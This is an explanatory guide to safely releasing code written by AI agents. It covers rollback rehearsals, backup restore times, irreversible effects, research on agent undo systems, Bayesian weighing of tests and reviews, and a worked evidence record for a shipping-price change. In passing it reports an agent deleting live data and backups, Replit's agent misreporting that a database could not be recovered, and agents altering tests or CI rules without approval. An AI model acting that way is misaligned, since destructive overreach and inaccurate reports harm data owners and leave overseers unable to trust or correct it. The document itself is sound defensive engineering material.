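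### What a rehearsal must demonstrate

Amazon doesn't rely on people to spot such problems by reading the code. AWS describes a test with three stages, run on servers that receive realistic traffic:

1. Put the new version on about half of the servers, so that both versions run together.
2. Put it on the rest.
3. Return all the servers to the old version in the same gradual way.

Each stage lasts long enough for every interface and scheduled job to run at least once. The test environment also has to resemble the live one. Amazon once missed a fault because each service in its test environment had only one server, so the old and new versions never ran at the same time. On another occasion, the test environment had several servers, but the team updated them all at once to save time.

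The rehearsal must roll back after the new version has written some data, because testing the old version on old data shows little about whether a rollback is safe. For the free-shipping rule, the shop could place a 60-dollar order under the new version, roll back to the old one and then refund the order. The old version may add 5 dollars to every refund because every customer used to pay that much for shipping. It would then refund a fee that this customer never paid. To prevent this, the team could first release a version that records the shipping fee paid on each order and uses that record for refunds, and turn on free shipping later.

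The rehearsal should also test whether someone who didn't write the plan can carry it out, using the access they would have at night, while a colleague times them. This soon reveals missing permissions or steps the author didn't write down. At the end, they should run the plan's check that the rollback worked and confirm that orders placed during the exercise are still there. If the database has changed since the rehearsal, the result is weak evidence that the rollback will still work.

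### Backups and the time to restore them

Redeploying a program doesn't restore its data, so if an agent deletes the customer table, the team needs a backup. Two measures describe how good the backup is. The recovery point is the latest moment to which the team can restore the data, and the recovery time is how long it takes until the service works again.

Suppose the shop makes a backup at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the table at 5 p.m. With the backup alone, the shop loses 15 hours of changes. Many databases also keep a transaction log, a record of every change since the last backup. If the shop copies this log to a safe place every five minutes, it loses at most about five minutes of changes.

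The recovery time depends on the amount of data. If the backup holds 500 GB and the system can copy 200 MB a second, copying takes:

500,000 MB ÷ 200 MB per second = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes

The database must then replay the changes in the log. If it replays them ten times as fast as they happened, 15 hours of changes take another 90 minutes. Preparing a server takes 20 minutes and checking the result takes 30, which brings the shop's total closure to about three hours. A manager who has heard only the first figure might promise customers a return within the hour. Backing up every six hours would limit the replay to 36 minutes.

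The replay must stop just before the agent's command, or it will delete the table again. A live second copy of the database protects against a broken machine but not against a bad command, because it repeats every change within moments, including the deletion.

Backups survive a destructive command only if the command can't reach them. O'Reilly's *Engineering for Data Durability* explains that an operator's error probably won't affect backups that are logically and physically separate from the main database. An article in ACM Queue (2018) similarly recommends keeping copies in different failure domains, so that no single failure can destroy them all. If an agent's credential can delete both the database and its backups, they share a failure domain, even if the backups are on another continent. Backups therefore need their own account and credentials, which no agent holds. PocketOS's backups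 lacked this separation.

A report that last night's backup succeeded shows only that a program wrote a file. The file may be missing a table that someone added in June, or the key that decrypts it may have been on the server that failed. Slides in the University of Washington's *Data Integrity*, drawn from a Google handbook, call backups useless because people care about restores. Ratnapala (2022), in *How Can We Make Data Integrity Easy?*, goes further and says that people need recovery rather than restores. For example, a restored database is of little use to a shop until customers can place orders again.

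A proper test therefore involves restoring the backup to a separate machine, starting the shop's program on it, checking the number of orders against the accounts, and looking up a few known customers. One successful restore is only modest evidence that the next will work. By the formula used for canaries, even twelve monthly restores without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 22%, with 95% confidence. Automatic weekly restores for a year, also without a failure, would lower that limit to about 6%.

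The team should also tell customers what is happening during a long restore. Google's *Data Integrity* gives the example of a fault that makes Gmail show an empty mailbox. If this lasts too long, users may believe their email is lost even though it is all still there.

### Effects that no rollback reaches

Some actions have effects outside the team's systems, or destroy the only copy of something. The team has to control these beforehand:

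| Effect | What remains possible afterwards | Control beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A message sent to customers | A correction | Hold bulk messages for ten minutes, and send a small batch first |
| A payment made | A request to return the money, which the recipient may refuse | Approval of the exact list, and a daily limit |
| A software package published | Withdrawal, which doesn't reach people who have already installed it | Approval separate from the merge |
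| A password or token exposed | Replacing it, and checking whether anyone used it | Keep it out of the agent's reach, and scan changes before upload |
| Data deleted without a copy | Partial reconstruction from other records | Soft deletion |

Soft deletion hides a record and marks it as deleted, but only removes it after a set period, such as 30 days. Railway's 48-hour delay for deleted volumes works the same way. The agent mustn't be able to shorten the period or permanently remove the records itself. A customer's legal right to have personal data erased may also limit the use of soft deletion.

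Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a scheme for sorting agents' actions before they happen. Its five classes are no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever would undo the action can write that state back without help from another person.
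- Nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

A compensable action has a known remedy at limited cost. Under the suggested policy, an agent may carry out restorable actions and report them afterwards. It needs permission or an agreed budget for compensable ones and must never take irreversible ones on its own.

The scheme's questions are more useful than its ratings. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the original ones. Of the other 73, 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which each team has to settle for its own systems.

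### Checking an agent's claim that it can undo something

Replit's agent wrongly told its user that the deleted database could not be recovered. Before an action, wrongly calling it reversible is the more dangerous mistake, because someone may approve a risky command because of that assurance. An agent may cite the documented undo command without having evidence that it will work in the current situation.

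Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo methods on small files and databases. The usual git command for undoing a commit worked in simple cases. But when a colleague had added a later commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. When the agent's commit completed a merge, undoing it restored the files but lost git's record that a merge was in progress.

Other methods undid the agent's change but destroyed someone else's work. In all eight trials where another person edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's edit. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared it with the original state would have passed. A safer method first checks whether anything has changed since the agent's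 action and, if so, asks a person how to proceed.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often undoing fails in practice. The results still help a reviewer decide what to ask an agent that calls a command reversible: where the saved copy is, who can restore it, what restoring it would do to later changes, and when someone last tested the restore. The answers should come from a read-only query or a trial on a copy of the data.

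The undo functions in coding agents also have gaps. Claude Code saves checkpoints that a user can rewind to. These cover edits made with the agent's own editing tool, but Anthropic warns that they don't cover changes made by shell commands, such as deleting a file. According to AWS, checkpoints in the command-line version of Kiro disappear when the session ends and leave out files outside the working directory.

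### What undo systems for agents can restore

Researchers have started to build more complete rollback systems. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Reversing effects outside the agent's own system was even rarer.

The clearest gains from rollback so far are in the agent's workspace. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its task when it gets stuck. It restores the files and the agent's record of the conversation, but adds a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only carry on from its mistakes and 87.8% with AgentRewind. Rewinding the conversation but not the files reduced success to 43.9%.

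In one task, a smaller model ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. An agent without AgentRewind tried and failed to recreate them. With AgentRewind, the agent rolled back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs it had already made and ran the program correctly.

Zhuang and colleagues built this benchmark themselves, and after each failed attempt the agent received feedback on which requirement it had missed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers created, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. This gain is probably a better guide to the benefit on other tasks. AgentRewind restores only the workspace's files, so it couldn't have helped PocketOS.

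Restoring only files can itself cause trouble. As *DeltaBox* (2026) points out, programs that are still running keep the discarded version in memory and no longer match the files on disk. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, address this by saving files and running programs together. Their system also covers changes to a remote database:

1. The agent's requests pass through an intermediary program.
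2. Before a change, the intermediary saves the rows that the change will affect.
3. It refuses any request that it doesn't know how to reverse.
4. On a rollback, it reverses the recorded changes, starting with the latest, and then restores the local files and programs.

This made administration tasks take only 1% to 3% longer. However, the prototype reverses only database operations, and it relies on nobody else changing the data the agent is using. In a live shop, customers change the same tables all day, so reversing the agent's work could overwrite their changes.

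*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays actions that cannot be reversed. The system lets the agent work on a temporary copy and holds its outgoing messages and requests until the whole task is finished. It then checks them together, which can catch a problem that isn't visible in any single step, such as a password that the agent read in a log and later included in a summary for colleagues. On 45 tasks chosen because they carried such risks, ordinary execution let a violation through every time. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon cannot recall a message after releasing it.

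These systems also differ in who controls the rollback. The agent in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) can ask to go back and must give a reason, but its request can't change anything directly. This arrangement also makes sense for live systems, because a rollback can itself destroy data. For example, if an agent recommended restoring last night's backup, the owner of the data could first check how many of today's orders that would erase.

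## Weighing the evidence together: one change from request to release

A rehearsed rollback limits the damage from a bad release, but someone still has to decide whether to release the change. By then the team has results from tests, reviewers and other checks, any of which may be wrong. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much these results together should raise or lower the team's confidence in the change.

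### Combining two imperfect checks

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 changes of a certain kind contain a serious defect. Before anyone checks it, a new change of that kind has a 20% chance of being defective. If a check catches 70% of defective changes and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, it passes 60 defective changes and 760 sound ones. A change that passes therefore has a 60 in 820 chance of being defective, or about 7.3%.

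The same calculation works for any starting figure if one uses odds, which here means the number of defective changes for each sound one:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − share of defective changes caught) ÷ (1 − share of sound changes rejected)

A 20% chance equals odds of 0.25, and 0.25 × 0.30 ÷ 0.95 gives odds of 0.079, which is again a 7.3% chance. A failed check moves the estimate much further than a pass does. This check rejects 140 defective changes and 40 sound ones, so a rejected change has a 78% chance of being defective.

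The value of a second check with the same error rates depends on whether it misses the same defects:

| Relation between the two checks | Defective changes that pass both | Chance that a change passing both is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18 | 2.4% |
| Independent, but some defects are harder for both | About 30 | 4.1% |
| The second misses everything the first missed | 60 | At least 7.3% |

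Independent checks give the best result because the second catches 70% of the defective changes that the first missed. The middle case assumes that each check catches 95% of the easy half of defects and 45% of the hard half. Each check still catches 70% on average, but nearly all the defective changes that pass both are hard ones. Ordinary practice is probably closer to this case, since a fault that appears only under unusual conditions is hard for any test or reader to find.

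If the second check misses every defective change that the first missed, it removes no more defective changes and may wrongly reject another 38 sound ones. That would raise the chance that a remaining change is defective to 7.7%.

### Why models share mistakes

As in the earlier shipping examples, a model can repeat its misreading of a request in its own tests. The code it has already written can also influence what it writes next. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models on short programming tasks. They collected faulty solutions, leaving out those with easily exposed faults, and asked the models to write tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one containing only the task description.

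Tests written in the same conversation as the code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. Both kinds ran over 95% of the code on average, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. The tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less, but they were more likely to detect it when they did, probably because their expected values were better. When a model could see the code, asking it to reason step by step or to verify its own tests didn't eliminate the difference. Detection rates were low partly because the faults chosen were difficult, and several of the models were small and cheap.

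Switching to another model helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, the figure cited earlier. Random wrong answers would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set of questions, which 349 models answered, agreement was 42%, against about 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When models acted as judges, they also overrated less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A team that uses the two best models as author and reviewer may therefore find that they share more errors than it expects.

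Multiple-choice questions are very different from software, but experiments with code support the same conclusion. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, running 48 versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared faults came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

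Partly overlapping checks are still useful. When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote on each answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 12 models and 224 problems. Voting achieved about 43% of the improvement possible with independent failures, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

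None of these experiments tested a typical code review, so their percentages don't apply directly to one. But the problem is relevant to current practice. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) sampled projects that had both human and agent pull requests. Of the agent pull requests with any recorded review, agents alone reviewed 57.6% and people alone reviewed 8.1%.

A second check is most useful when it uses information the first one lacked. A manager can supply expected values, a run on the old code can show what changed, and customers' orders can reveal conditions nobody described. A second model that reads the same diff and ambiguous request has none of this additional information.

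### Where the starting figure could come from

The 20% was hypothetical. One way to replace it is to look at what happens to agents' changes after they merge.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests in popular projects. They looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, edited at least one of the same files and merged within 30 days. Among the 4,505 agent pull requests they could observe for the full 30 days, 22.9% had such a follow-up. The share fell to 4.5% when they counted only follow-ups that people and a language model judged to have repaired something the earlier change had introduced.

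To compare agents fairly with people, the study limited both groups to the same period. Confirmed fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' merges and 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). For 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, the agent that made the original change also opened the fix, so the misunderstanding that caused a fault could carry over into its repair.

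Other studies are more favourable to agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for signs of a revert within 90 days of a merge. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted reverted commits, including those that never went through a pull request.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.68% | 2.34% |
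| Sign of a revert within 90 days (Kraishan) | 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin; Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code close to the human rate | 11.5% |
| Reverted commits (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*) | 1.1% for Claude Code | 1.6% |
| | 1.38% for OpenHands | 1.03% |
| | 0.17% for Aider | 0.90% |

The studies disagree partly because they find agents' work in different ways. Researchers who search pull requests find 814,522 by Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code, while those who search commits find 843 by Codex and 850,157 by Claude Code. Studies using the two methods therefore cover largely different agents, projects and kinds of work.

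Kraishan's rates may also be misleading. For each pull request, he took the file it had changed most and searched later commits to that file for revert messages, so he would apparently also count a commit that reversed somebody else's change. About 71% of the agent pull requests in his collection came from projects outside the human sample. People also choose which agent gets which task, so Devin's higher rate may reflect harder tasks.

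*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of merged code in 215 projects. Agents' lines were not modified sooner than people's, and bug fixes made up similar shares of the modifications (35.6% for agents and 32.5% for people). The study also shows how easily automatic classification can go wrong. A search for the security keyword "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add to their commits, which created a false difference between agents and people.

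Reverts undercount defects here for the same reasons as in the study of 802 developers. Kraishan's method also misses faults that someone removes by quietly rewriting the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues don't count fixes in other files, fixes after 30 days, or repairs inside a pull request with another purpose. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that merging had not prevented new problems, including some severe bugs.

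All these rates describe changes that had already passed whatever checks the projects used. A team can estimate its rate before checking by running Bayes' rule backwards. Suppose 5% of its merged changes are later found defective, and its merge check passes 95% of sound changes and 30% of defective ones, as in the earlier example. The odds of a defect before the check were 0.053 × 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or 0.167, which means about 14% of changes were defective. If only half of the defects were found, the true rate after merging was 10%, and the rate before the check was about 26%.

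A starting figure of 20% would be reasonable for such a team. The team's own recent changes are a better guide than the published averages, most of which describe agents from 2025. Even a rough estimate is useful, because the team can see how much the result depends on it. After two independent passes, a starting figure of 10% falls to 1.1%, and one of 40% falls to 6.2%.

### An evidence record for new shipping prices

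The online shop wants to stop charging a flat $5 for shipping small orders. A parcel carrier's web service quotes prices by weight and destination, and the manager asks an agent to connect the checkout to it. The risk is moderate, because a fault could overcharge customers but the shop can refund them and return to the flat fee. Since the change affects what customers pay, the team applies its standard for serious changes.

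The team keeps an evidence record with the change. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives a good reason for keeping one, which is that nobody can ask an agent to explain a change after its session ends, as they could ask a colleague months later. CI, rather than the agent, enters the test results and links each one to its run.

Before the agent starts, the manager approves four criteria:

1. Orders of 50 dollars or more after coupons still ship free.
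2. Smaller orders pay exactly the price that the carrier quotes.
3. If the carrier hasn't replied within two seconds, the customer pays the old 5-dollar fee.
4. Customers pay the fee they saw at the checkout. Old versions of the mobile app can display only 5 dollars, so small orders from those versions still cost 5 dollars to ship.

A separate session of the same model writes 14 tests from these criteria without seeing the code, and a programmer checks the expected values. The agent's first version fails one item, so the record covers two versions:

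| Item | First version, commit `4c1e07` | Second version, commit `9b72d3` |
|---|---|---|
| New tests on the old code | 9 of 14 fail because the old code charges 5 dollars | 9 of 16 fail for the same reason |
| New tests on this version | All 14 pass | All 16 pass |
| Changed lines that tests run | 57 of 60 | 62 of 62 |
| Inserted faults, without equivalent ones | 47 of 50 detected; the other 3 affect how the checkout waits for the carrier | 53 of 54 detected; the other one changes only the wording of a log entry |
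| Contracts | The carrier's test service, the warehouse program and the old app all work | Same result in a new run |
| Review | An AI reviewer finds nothing; a programmer questions a 30-second wait | Two people approve, including the owner of the checkout |
| Rollback rehearsal | Not started | Flag off in 40 seconds, old package back in 7 minutes; a refund made afterwards returns the right fee |
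| Canary | Not started | 112 failures in 100,000 requests, against 100 for the old version; no wrong fee on 600 small orders |
| Not checked | Slow replies from the carrier | Traffic on a sale day, the carrier's December surcharges, and the effect of the new prices on sales |
| Decision | Do not merge | Merge, then release in stages |

Nine of the first 14 tests fail on the old code, which shows that they depend on the new prices. The other five pass on both versions, including two that test what happens when the carrier's service is down. Those two could not have failed on the old code, which already charged 5 dollars for every small order, so comparing the two versions provides no evidence about the third criterion.

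The inserted faults provide that missing evidence. The tests failed to catch three of them, including one that changed a waiting time from 30 seconds to 31. A programmer asks why the code contains a 30-second wait when the manager set a limit of two seconds. The agent had allowed two seconds to connect to the carrier and another 30 for the reply. The session that wrote the tests made a similar mistake, because it tested a service that was down but never one that accepted a request and then answered slowly.

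The programmer writes a test in which a stand-in for the carrier replies after five seconds. The checkout waits the full five seconds and charges the quoted price, contrary to the third criterion. The test fails the same way on every run, and the manager confirms that the limit applies to the whole exchange.

The team refuses the merge because the new test has demonstrated the fault, so the first version is practically certain to be defective. That version passed its 14 original tests, its contract checks and the AI review. These results would matter if there were real doubt about the fault, but passing checks on other behaviour can't make a demonstrated fault less likely.

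The team tells the agent which requirement it missed, and the agent sets a single two-second limit for the whole exchange. The programmer adds another test, in which the carrier's reply stops halfway. CI then repeats every check on the new commit, and both reviewers read the new version, because the earlier results apply only to the earlier commit, `4c1e07`.

The second version shouldn't automatically start with the same 20% chance of a defect. A fault in one part of a change can be a sign of others, and changes that need a lot of rework seem to be riskier. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, among agents' merged pull requests in the same project, one with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix.

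Suppose the team raises its starting estimate of the chance of a defect to 30%. If tests and human review work like the two checks that tend to miss the same defects, passing both lowers that chance to about 6.8%. Passing a canary that would reveal half of the remaining defects and stop 5% of sound releases lowers it to about 3.7%. At an average loss of $5,000 per defect, the expected loss is about $185, which is too little to justify another week of checking. These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if the expected loss were three times as high.

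The canary's results are reassuring but limited. The difference in failed requests gives a z of 0.8, well below the team's stopping limit of 3. None of the 600 orders had a wrong fee, which rules out an error rate above about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The carrier replied too late on seven of those orders, and all seven customers correctly paid 5 dollars. This evidence comes from real conditions, but seven successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, so the test with the slow stand-in remains the better evidence for the repair.

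Each unchecked item also needs someone to accept it. The manager agrees to compare sales after a month, because a small fault and customers' dislike of higher prices would look the same in the canary results. An engineer takes on the sale-day load test, and the team will return to the flat fee before the next sale if he hasn't finished it. Someone else will check the carrier's prices on 1 December.

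### Findings that should stop a change

Some findings should stop a merge even if every other result is good:

- A test of an approved criterion fails every time. The change has a known fault, and success elsewhere doesn't repair it.
- The agent has altered a test, a CI rule or the list of approvers without separate approval. Any later pass may come from a weakened check.
- The results or approvals belong to a different commit. Nobody has checked the code that would merge.
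- The change would break a program that relies on the interface, and that program's owner hasn't agreed. The team's own tests won't show the damage.
- Nobody can say what the right result is. The tests can then only confirm that the code does what it does.

Others should stop a deployment:

- The package differs from the one that the team tested. Even a small difference in a dependency can change how the software behaves.
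- The rollback rehearsal failed, or nobody has restored a backup of data that the change could destroy. The team would have to invent a remedy during the outage.
- The monitoring data is missing. A canary without data looks the same as one without failures.
- The canary has crossed a stopping limit. The team chose that limit before it had a disappointing result to explain away.
- The agent can reach a credential that deletes live data or backups. It could then cause damage outside the release, where tests, reviews and canaries offer no protection.
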